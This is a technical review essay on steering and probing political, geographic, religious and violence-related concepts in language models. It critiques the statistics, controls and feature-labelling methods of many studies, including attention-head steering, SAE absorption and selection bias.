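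### Steering the political compass in five languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent on economic and social axes. The team worded the request accompanying each proposition in 11 ways. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English.

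They then tried to move one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on every attention head to separate liberal from conservative texts, with 1,280 of each. The best probe, on head 19 of layer 30, was 90% accurate, and some heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 exceeded 80%. For the 256 most accurate heads, they computed the difference in means between the two kinds of text, scaled it to a length of 1, and added it to the head's output:

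output′ = output + ασv

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. With α at 25, steering in either direction moved the English answers towards the intended side of the compass for all 11 wordings. The vectors came from English texts, but they also shifted answers to the questionnaire in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is a stronger test of transfer than most political steering studies offer.

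However, the push was enormous. Suppose the team measured σ over the training texts, half of them liberal and half conservative. The two averages can then be at most 2σ apart, because even if every text sat exactly at its group's average, the standard deviation would be half the distance between them. A push of 25σ is therefore at least 12.5 times the distance between the average liberal text and the average conservative one. Activations that far out probably never occur in ordinary use, and the study reports no random push of the same size for comparison. (Kim and colleagues also used strengths of up to 30, but they didn't scale their probe weights to a length of 1, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

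The damage is visible in the answers that the team couldn't use, because the model had refused or written something irrelevant:

| Average unusable answers | English | Turkish | Romanian | Slovenian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Steered conservative (α = 25) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Steered liberal (α = 25) | 1.4 | 32.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 14.5 |

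The paper labels these figures as counts, although its text treats similar figures for the unsteered models as percentages. If they are counts, the model failed to answer more than half of the 62 propositions in Turkish when steered left. At α = 30, the model gave about 35 unusable answers in Romanian whether steered left or right.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because the model was trained on different amounts of data in each. That could explain a difference in how well Slovenian and French hold up, but not why Turkish breaks down only when steered left and Romanian mostly when steered right. *IDEEA* (2026) describes "refusal collapse" as a failure mode of steering heads this way, and proposes choosing a different direction for each input.

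Missing answers could also distort the result. The paper doesn't explain how they were scored. If they add nothing to the total, a model that stops answering will drift towards a fixed point on the compass, whatever its political stance. The score could also move if steering makes the model more or less likely to agree with propositions in general. Gurgurov and colleagues checked the balance of "agree" and "disagree" for the unsteered models, and the same count after steering would show whether this happened.

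### Is a quarter of the heads a location?

The team steered 256 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, or a quarter of them. The experiment doesn't test whether these heads matter more than others, although the team takes the result as support for the idea that certain heads disproportionately influence political perspective. Testing that would require steering 256 heads chosen at random, or the 256 with the worst probes, at the same strength. The paper's other setting steered 512 heads, half of the total, which further weakens the claim that political perspective is located in particular heads.

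The arithmetic of attention gives another reason for doubt. Each head's output oₕ passes through its own matrix Wₕ, and the layer adds the results to the residual stream. With steering, a layer's contribution becomes

Σ Wₕ(oₕ + ασₕvₕ) = Σ Wₕoₕ + u, where u = α Σ σₕWₕvₕ

Because the vector u is the same for every text, steering any number of heads in a layer is identical to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream there. The experiment is good evidence that adding such vectors at many layers can shift political answers, but it would give the same result if the heads were merely a convenient place to compute the vectors.

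Steering fewer heads would better test whether political stance is located in particular heads. That claim would be much more convincing if steering ten heads produced most of the effect of steering 256, and steering ten others with pushes of the same size produced almost none. Removing the political component from the first ten should then also reduce the model's political lean on ordinary prompts.

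### Detecting bias, voting and rewriting

The compass experiment prompts the model for its own opinions. In a 2025 conference paper and again in the 2026 thesis, Zhang tested whether directions fitted to lawmakers' names also affect other political tasks. The paper and thesis both use Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

In the first task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 statements in the style of 40 lawmakers, on subjects such as abortion and aid to Ukraine. Zhang asked each model whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative, and steered it at seven strengths from −30 (left) to 30 (right). The table shows the correlation between the strength and the average label:

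| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative number means that a model steered left calls more statements conservative. Llama-2 did this clearly, labelling most of the statements conservative at −30 and liberal at 30, as if the centre had moved with it. (The stated scoring gives "liberal" 2 and "conservative" −2, which would make this correlation positive, so the scoring or the signs must be reversed somewhere.)

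These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each is calculated from only seven averages, so a value between about −0.75 and 0.75 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Five of the 15 correlations fall in that range. A correlation also measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, regardless of how steep it is. If the average label rose from 0.01 to 0.07 in equal steps, the correlation would be 1, even though almost no answers had changed.

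Llama-3.1 mostly went the other way, labeling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and its perception of bias on one axis. Steering may instead have made the word "liberal" more likely without changing the model's political perspective. Neither explanation fits all the results, because the sign of the effect changes with the number of heads in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen.

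In the second task, the models had to say how a liberal or a conservative would vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang limited the steering strength to ±20 because ±30 often produced unreadable text. The liberal voter chose Biden almost regardless of the steering. For the conservative voter, steering right made Llama-3.1 choose Trump more often but made Llama-2 choose Biden more often. The conference paper describes Qwen as largely resistant to steering, while the thesis describes a modest shift to the right.

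The thesis suggests that the model may have partly separate structures for ideology, or that the stated persona may fix the answer too firmly for steering to change it. The second explanation seems simpler. A prompt that describes the voter as liberal already contains most of the answer, and a model that changed its prediction would be wrong about liberals. A fairer test would ask about a voter with no stated politics.

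In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and GPT-5 rated the results. Steering shifted the rewrites in the expected directions. When steered left, the model added "systemic oppression" to a sentence on transgender rights, and when steered right, it stressed individual actions and then became incoherent.

Whether it is easier to steer a model left or right therefore depends on the task. Zhang reports that steering right had more effect in bias detection, but that steering left gave more fluent rewrites, and attributes the imbalance to the models' training. The study had no random control, so the imbalance could also come from the choice of baseline, as the OLMo figures illustrate. If any large change to Llama-2's representations made it answer "liberal" more often, steering right would look stronger for that reason alone.

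Zhang also applied the method to images, using Janus-Pro, a model that generates both text and pictures with the same network. Steering left gave pictures of "A politician" softer expressions, and steering right gave them sterner ones. At a strength of 100, steering left put Hillary Clinton in a high-collared Zhongshan suit, which many people associate with Communist China. This is odd for a direction fitted to votes in the US Congress, but a few pictures aren't enough to tell how regularly it happens.

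### Anthropic's test of 29 features

After Templeton and colleagues showed that features could change what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the changes with benchmarks. It is the most systematic look at side effects. It used 29 features from the 34-million-feature dictionary, including left-wing ideology, opposition to abortion, immigrants taking jobs, political neutrality, hatred of ethnic or religious groups, and Asian countries and culture (Durmus and colleagues, 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*).

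Anthropic varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Steering between −5 and 5 still had large effects on the model's answers to political multiple-choice questions. Raising the factor from −5 to 5 for the anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the same change for the left-wing feature reduced it by 47 points.

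But the features' labels were a poor guide to what else would change. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic identified the features by the texts that activate them, and notes that a feature's effect on output need not match those texts.

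Some of this spillover may reflect which opinions appear together in the training data. The appendix compares steering with ordinary instructions. Telling Claude to generally oppose abortion, rather than generally support abortion rights, raised anti-abortion answers from 12.8% to 83% and anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%. The spillover from these instructions was half as large as the intended effect, compared with 43% when steering the anti-abortion feature. With more strongly worded instructions, however, it was only 14%, so the comparison is rough. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning a model on one political topic also shifts its stance on others.

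Anthropic's most encouraging result came from two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives. Turning them up lowered bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, including religion and nationality. The "multiple perspectives" feature did so without reducing accuracy, so the model probably had not just started guessing.

Turning up a political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutral. Choosing at random would also give 50% if each question has two options, and Anthropic tested no random directions for comparison. It also acknowledges that its estimates are noisy because they rest on ten samples per question.

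The study leaves open whether steering features changes religious or national bias. Its discussion gives no separate figures for either kind of bias, and doesn't say whether the feature for hatred of religious groups affected them. Later work hasn't answered this. Gamboa and colleagues included both kinds of bias when they silenced neurons, but they didn't steer features for particular religions or countries. Gurnee and Tegmark's space neurons affected predictions about climate and Europe, not judgements about the people who live in a place.

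The nearest follow-up on social bias is Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They found that SAE features may help identify when a clinical model relies on a patient's demographics, but steering those features to reduce the bias was of only "marginal utility" in realistic tasks.

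## Which of these categories are easiest and hardest to isolate?

The categories can't be ranked by their published scores, because each study used a different measure. Gurnee and Tegmark's best probe had an R-squared of about 0.91 for places around the world, the best attention head that Kim and colleagues found in Llama-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 for members of Congress, and Tam's probe had an AUC of 0.935 for tweets. Simbeck and Mahran counted features, such as the 45 that Islam shares with violence in Gemma-2-2b. Although the first three scores all have a maximum of 1, the same probe would get very different numbers on the three scales.

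Take a probe with an AUC of 0.935 on two parties of equal size, and suppose its readings for each party form a bell curve of the same width. The party averages are then d = 2.14 standard deviations apart. If we code the parties as 0 and 1 and score the same readings in the other two ways, we get

R² = d² / (d² + 4) = 0.53

Spearman correlation = 0.87 × (2 × AUC − 1) = 0.75

The scores also mean little without a baseline. Country averages alone scored higher than every probe for places, while the best attention head for lawmakers scored above the 0.75 expected from a probe that detects only party. By this comparison, political stance is easier to isolate than geography. The counts for religions can't be compared with these scores because they depend on how many terms and SAEs the researchers used.

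### Five tests

A fairer way to compare the categories is to ask the same five questions about each. Is there a standard outside the model to check the result against? How much of the result could come from particular words? How many dimensions does the category have? Does the probe or direction work on data unlike the data it came from? Does changing the representation change what the model writes?

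| | Outside standard | Particular words | Dimensions | Transfer to new data | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Coordinates, which nobody disputes | Averaged word vectors alone give an R² of 0.50–0.59 | Two | Partial for an unseen country, poor for an unseen continent | Removing single neurons hurts some predictions about climate and Europe; no random control |
| Politicians' left–right position | Voting scores, doubtful for some members | The prompt contains little except a name | One, by assumption | Good for US news outlets, uneven for foreign parties | Pushing left and right moves essays in opposite directions; no random control |
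| Party in tweets | The author's party, which may not show in the tweet | Unknown, since there is no word-frequency baseline | Unknown | Untested on new authors | A few printed examples, some of which don't move as expected |
| Violence and harm | Annotators' judgements, or the dataset a text came from | High: probes flag harmless questions with alarming words | At least four senses | Poor: probes catch 0–43% of harmful requests from new datasets | Good for harmful requests, none for violence as a topic |
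| Religions | Clear for a topic, none for a link with violence | High: 12 or 13 terms per religion in one sentence frame | Unknown: a topic, a group of people or a viewpoint | Untested for single religions | An Islamic cue changes financial answers, but this doesn't locate a concept |

Places are the easiest category to find. Their labels are beyond dispute and the number of dimensions is known in advance, so when a probe fails on a continent left out of its training data, the problem is in the probe or the model, not the labels. American politicians come second. Their scores are debatable, but probes trained on them also ordered news outlets, a harder test than any the place probes passed.

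Putting places first is partly a judgement, because it gives more weight to good labels than to causal evidence. Kim and colleagues pushed a model's essays left or right, but nobody has yet moved a city in a model's answers by changing its coordinates. For steering a model rather than measuring what it represents, politicians should probably come first. Party in tweets ranks below both because Tam's tests were weaker, though it concerns much the same subject as the lawmakers' scores.

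The order of the last two is mostly judgement. Researchers have tested representations of harm on unfamiliar data and seen them fail, but hardly anyone has run such tests on individual religions. If they did, religion as a topic would probably prove easier to isolate than violence. People agree that a mosque is Islamic and a synagogue is Jewish, and each religion has its own words. They agree much less on whether a boxing report or a history of the Crusades is violent, and the answer depends on which sense of violence they mean.

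A link between Islam and violence in a language model is harder to isolate than either concept alone, because researchers must first isolate both concepts cleanly, and a mistake in either can create a false overlap or hide a real one.

### Many concepts through one method

No study seems to have tested all of these categories with one method on one model, which would be the obvious way to rank them. Two studies from 2025 did compare methods on a large number of concepts at once.

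Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and scored them all by AUC, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-9B. Two of the tasks come close to our categories: identifying whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan, and whether a historical figure was a politician. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them.

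They then imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the options made the final scores slightly worse on average, and the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes gave no average advantage with few training examples or with unbalanced classes, and did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

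They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, for example because the team had translated the texts or altered the names. Some of the chosen features had little to do with the task. The top eight features for detecting whether a sentence mentions a living room included one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024.

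The paper contradicts itself on the corresponding result for politicians. It reports that the AUC rose by 0.077 after the team discarded less relevant features, then concludes that the task needs all eight features. If the AUC did rise, a few features are enough, but if it actually fell, the model's information about who is a politician is spread over several. Geography is the easiest category, but it may not be easy for an SAE, because Kantamneni and colleagues cite a finding by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) that SAE features were worse than neurons at disentangling geographic data.

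The second study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers steering as well as detection. It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contain each concept, along with harder negative examples that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

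| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored an AUC of 0.914, and the linear probe scored only 0.026 higher. This is partly because a language model wrote the texts, and a model that has to work a concept into a paragraph tends to use the most obvious words for it. Even so, the result shows that an AUC above 0.9 can come almost entirely from the words in the texts rather than from the model under study, which is why the missing word-frequency baseline for Tam's tweets matters so much.

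The lowest detection score, an average AUC of 0.695, is the most relevant to searches for social concepts. It measures how well each feature detects the concept named in its own label. When the team used labelled examples to find the best feature for the same concept, the average rose to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contain a useful feature, but the published labels identify the wrong one. The team partly blames the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A researcher who searches Neuronpedia for "Islam" could easily end up with a poor feature for it.

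Linear probes were nearly the best method for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that detection and steering require different directions. But all these scores are averages over 500 assorted concepts, so they can be used to rank the methods but not the categories.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, including those on politics, history and law. A feature gets a tag if it is active on most posts with that tag and few posts without it. Steering with features chosen this way came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting.

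The result shows that some SAE features control what their labels describe, but not that an SAE has such a feature for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum, so a tag for Islam would have dropped out if no feature had matched it. They also describe steering with features as a form of "controlled damage" that is of little use in production.

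### Why an SAE may have no feature for Islam

One reason is that an SAE can divide a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a "math" feature that becomes separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger SAE. This problem is manageable because someone who finds all the parts can add them up.

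Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one concept always comes with another, as mosques come with Islam. Suppose a model represents anything Islamic with a direction a of length 1, and whatever is specific to mosques with a direction b of length 1 at right angles to it. The activation for "mosque" is then a + b. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct it, with a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. But it could also learn a mosque feature that points along a + b and switch off the Islam feature whenever a text mentions a mosque:

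a + b = √2 × (a + b)/√2

The second solution uses one active feature with a strength of 1.41 and gives an equally good reconstruction, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The SAE then learns a feature that appears to represent Islam on its Neuronpedia page and activates on Ramadan and the Quran, but not on mosques.

The mosque example is hypothetical, but Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with spelling. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds to words starting with S but not to "short", which activates a separate feature instead. That feature's direction is only slightly similar to that of a probe for the letter S (a cosine of 0.12), but it activates about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Removing the S component from it eliminated most of its effect on the model's answer about the first letter.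 The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

All four of our categories contain hierarchies of this kind. Cardiff is in Wales, a bombing is an act of violence, and a supporter of gun rights is usually a conservative. The last is only a tendency, so absorption may be weaker there. Absorption would affect Simbeck and Mahran's counts. If "mosque", "halal" and "burka" each had a feature that had absorbed the general direction for Islam, the number of features the three prompts share would understate how much the model's own representations have in common.

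Another SAE might also divide the same activations quite differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In Pythia-160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

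Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. The features that were active most often tended to be shared, so features for common topics may be more consistent. But SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, like those in Llama Scope, were less consistent than those trained with the older sparsity penalty. Given this variation between training runs, a second SAE could easily remove or double Islam's one-feature lead in Llama-3.1-8B. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites two more studies that found such instability.

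Some features may represent words more than concepts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked at the ten output tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. For about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models, these tokens formed a coherent cluster, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". That share depends on a threshold Liu and Deng chose, and their test is partly based on whether the ten tokens are spelt alike. A feature that promotes "mosque", "mosques" and "Mosque" would do well on it, while one that promotes "mosque", "Ramadan" and "halal" might fail, although the second is much closer to what most people mean by a concept of Islam.

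*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues from the poor benchmark results that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. In those benchmarks, the researcher names the concept first and the SAE has to detect or steer it. A probe has an advantage at this because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. An SAE is better suited to open questions, such as which features predict the party of the person giving a speech in Congress. An SAE trained on such speeches produced features for tax cuts for the wealthy, postal reform and criticism of Congress for doing nothing, without anyone having to think of them in advance.

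This seems right, though limited, and it suggests using the two tools for different jobs when studying religion. A labelled probe would be better for finding Islam in the model, and an SAE could then be used to look for what else the model activates alongside it. Those candidates would still need testing. For example, the same speeches also produced a feature for North Dakota, which might predict party only because of who represented the state at the time.

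### Does a direction keep its meaning?

Even a well-isolated direction may stop tracking its concept when the context changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed whole conversations to the model and checked whether true answers still scored higher. In one conversation the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it ends up describing itself as a god.

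The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but on questions about the subject of the conversation it scored false answers higher than true ones. In the first conversation, the accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 99% to 95% on general questions.

The team had tried to rule out the possibility that the probe merely detects which answer the model is supposed to give by including training examples where the user had asked for the opposite of every correct answer. The reversal still occurred. It was much weaker after a science-fiction story, and in a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations change with the role the model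 is playing. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and very small in the 4-billion version, so the small models used in most of the case studies may be more stable than larger ones.

Those experiments covered truth and, more briefly, ethics. *Persona Perspectives*, by Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), tests politics directly. They told Llama-3.1-8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and recorded activations for 9,493 common words. They built 33 axes for each persona from pairs of opposite words, including liberal–conservative and good–bad.

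Without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, the same was true of words closer to "conservative" (0.79). Seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters changed in similar ways. The changes also resembled the differences between word embeddings trained on liberal and on conservative texts (an average correlation of 0.64), so they are unlikely to be random.

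Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt the axes for each persona, so these correlations don't show whether a fixed political probe would fail. Their tests of truth and morality did use fixed probes, trained without a persona on uncontroversial statements. With either persona, the probes remained accurate on new uncontroversial statements, except for one that used SAE features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. On controversial subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, the probes' readings depended on the persona. For moral positions that conservatives usually hold, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% with the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% with the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

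Part of this effect may come from measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, where the probes may partly detect whether the model is about to agree. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt except the persona instruction cut the differences between the political axes by about half, which is still a substantial shift for one sentence of instructions.

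Neither study tested places, religions or violence, but general facts held up in both, so a probe for latitude would probably still work after a change of persona. Probes for a text's left–right position or for whether it approves of violence look more vulnerable, because a liberal and a conservative, or a believer and a critic, would judge the same passage differently. This inference from other concepts is a further reason to rank places first.

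Personas also affect steering. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the model along one axis and measured how its judgements changed on another, for instance whether a push towards "soft" made it rate words as "good". Under each persona, the side effects matched that persona's own arrangement of the axes more closely than the opposite persona's (correlations of 0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal persona, and 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative one). The side effects of a political direction may therefore differ between a developer's test with an empty system prompt and a conversation in which a user asks the model to take a side.

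## How are these findings reported, and what should a report contain?

Most people who hear about these studies will read only the title and abstract, which often claim more than the experiments tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this problem, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, among four ways a finding can fail. In its example, a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept, then reports that the network computes it.

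### Claims and the evidence under them

Simbeck and Mahran make two incompatible claims about geography. They write in the abstract that the models' geographic associations "largely reflect real-world religious demographics", but in the discussion that these associations follow "cultural salience more than statistical reality". They base both claims on the same keyword counts, which they never compared with population figures.

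Their examples don't settle the matter either. They take Judaism's narrow footprint and Islam's global spread as signs of salience, but demographics would predict the same pattern, since most Jews live in a few countries and Muslims live across several continents. The near-absence of South America is a better example, because most South Americans are Christian and demographics wouldn't predict it.

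They also write that smaller models such as GPT-2 small show more exaggerated associations, and give Hinduism and crime as the example. But in their table, Hinduism's lead over the next religion is smaller in GPT-2 small (0.25 percentage points) than in the far larger Llama-3.1-8B (1.18). They warn that stable representations make stereotypes harder to remove, but they didn't try to remove one.

The paper has no limitations section, but Simbeck and Mahran say they didn't revalidate the SAEs, and they caution that findings from one architecture can't be generalised to others. A headline closer to the evidence would be that, in five models from three families, the Islamic prompts shared one to eight more features with the violence prompts than any other religion's prompts did.

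Tam's experiments don't directly test her claim that partisan bias is "a structural property of how these models encode information about their users". Members of Congress, not users of the model, wrote the tweets she used, and none of her experiments varied who was asking. To test the claim, she could give the model conversations in which users reveal their politics, then ask the same neutral question in each. The claim would have direct support if the answers differed between liberal and conservative users and ablating the direction removed the difference.

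Her list of limits is more careful. She studied one model, and larger or newer ones may spread partisanship over several layers, or the intervention may work less well on them. Her direction is defined by the difference between tweets from Republican and Democratic members of Congress, which may not match other notions of partisanship. She also notes that later alignment training may patch the behaviours she found, although the abstract describes partisan bias as "not a bug to be patched".

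Kim and colleagues write about large language models in general, but they tested three models with 7 billion parameters. One of these, Vicuna, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so the three models come from two families. The abstract also presents the probes as a way to monitor a model's political stance, but the body leaves a systematic evaluation of this to future work.

The study's stated limitations are that its results may not hold for larger models or less polarised countries, that it is a first demonstration, and that GPT-4o may be a biased judge of slant. These are sensible, but the list omits that party membership alone could produce much of the correlation, which is the most important limitation for the headline score.

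### The best of a thousand heads

Llama-2's score of 0.854 is the highest among its 1,024 attention heads. Splitting the lawmakers into two halves guards against ordinary overfitting, but Kim and colleagues used the same 552 people to choose the best head and to report its score.

Suppose all 1,024 heads are equally good, and each would have a correlation of ρ with the voting scores if there were an unlimited supply of lawmakers. With only 552, each head's measured score will miss ρ by chance, with a standard error of roughly

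(1 − ρ²) / √552

If these errors are independent and bell-shaped, the luckiest of the 1,024 heads will land about 3.25 standard errors above ρ.

| True correlation of every head | Standard error | Expected score of the best head | The same head on new lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

We can check the first row against real results, because Kim and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled voting scores. These probes reached 0.14 to 0.16, which they describe as chance performance. A single head would average 0 on shuffled scores, so the reported figures are presumably for the best head. They are almost exactly what we would expect by chance from the best of 1,024 heads.

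The last row is a worst case because it assumes the heads' errors are independent. They aren't, since the heads read from the same residual stream and probably misplace many of the same lawmakers. If 60% of the variance in the errors is common to all heads, the excess is multiplied by √0.4, which reduces it from 0.05 to about 0.03. Some heads are also presumably better than others, in which case part of the top-scoring head's lead is real.

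Selection therefore can't explain away the result for Congress. But it could easily determine which head or layer ranks first, so a report that locates ideology in layer 15 needs to confirm this with a second sample of politicians. Selection is a much bigger problem in small samples. With 50 politicians instead of 552, the best head would reach nearly 0.5 on shuffled scores.

Kim and colleagues also used these lawmakers to choose the 32 heads for their combined prediction and to pick the penalty λ from seven values. Their test on news outlets avoids the problem because they didn't use any outlets to choose the heads. For Congress, they could set aside a third of the lawmakers, make every choice using the rest, and then score the chosen head once on that third. This would need no new activations.

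Shuffled labels don't catch every false finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They made so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper similarly ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older Google language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some components still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove those correlations, but a probe on the random network also beat chance.

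A probe can do this because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received. Comparing a trained model with random versions of itself would show how much of a probe's score comes from training. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so twenty are enough for a test at the 5% level. For Tam's tweets, this control would address the same concern as a word-frequency baseline, which is missing.

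### Labels that a machine wrote

Misleading feature labels are an older problem than SAEs. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), the lesson of *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) is that an explanation depends on the data used to find the strongest activations. Suppose a feature responds to crowds. In news reports, its top texts might all describe riots, and someone would label it "civil unrest". In travel writing, the same feature might seem to respond to festivals.

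Simbeck and Mahran cite the 2021 paper as a reason to move from neurons to SAE features. But they searched each feature's top texts for crime words, so the same illusion could affect their counts. The SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama were also trained on three different text collections. If Neuronpedia drew its example texts from those collections, the difference could help explain why crime words are about two to three times as common in the GPT-2 texts as in most of the others.

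*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a standard procedure that produces Neuronpedia's labels. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label. Another uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The label gets a high score if the predictions are accurate.

Chen found that a rule can get a high score on one version of this test without reading the label. In that version, the scoring model sees a short text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia had stored such tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, from one of the SAE collections that Simbeck and Mahran used. In 91.3% of the texts that activated a feature, its strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with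 0.838 for the language models that had read the label. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that a scorer gets right.)

The 0.979 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code. If the marks in the non-activating texts had been placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, still slightly above the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on where they are, scored 0.969.

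The labels still contain real information. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. On ordinary text without the cue, another scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it received the right label and at 0.013 when it received another feature's label. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence of that information, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

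Other tests rely less on the stored examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a test that generates new texts from the label and checks whether they activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without using labels. One of its two methods is intruder detection, which tests whether a feature's texts have enough in common for a judge to spot one that doesn't belong.

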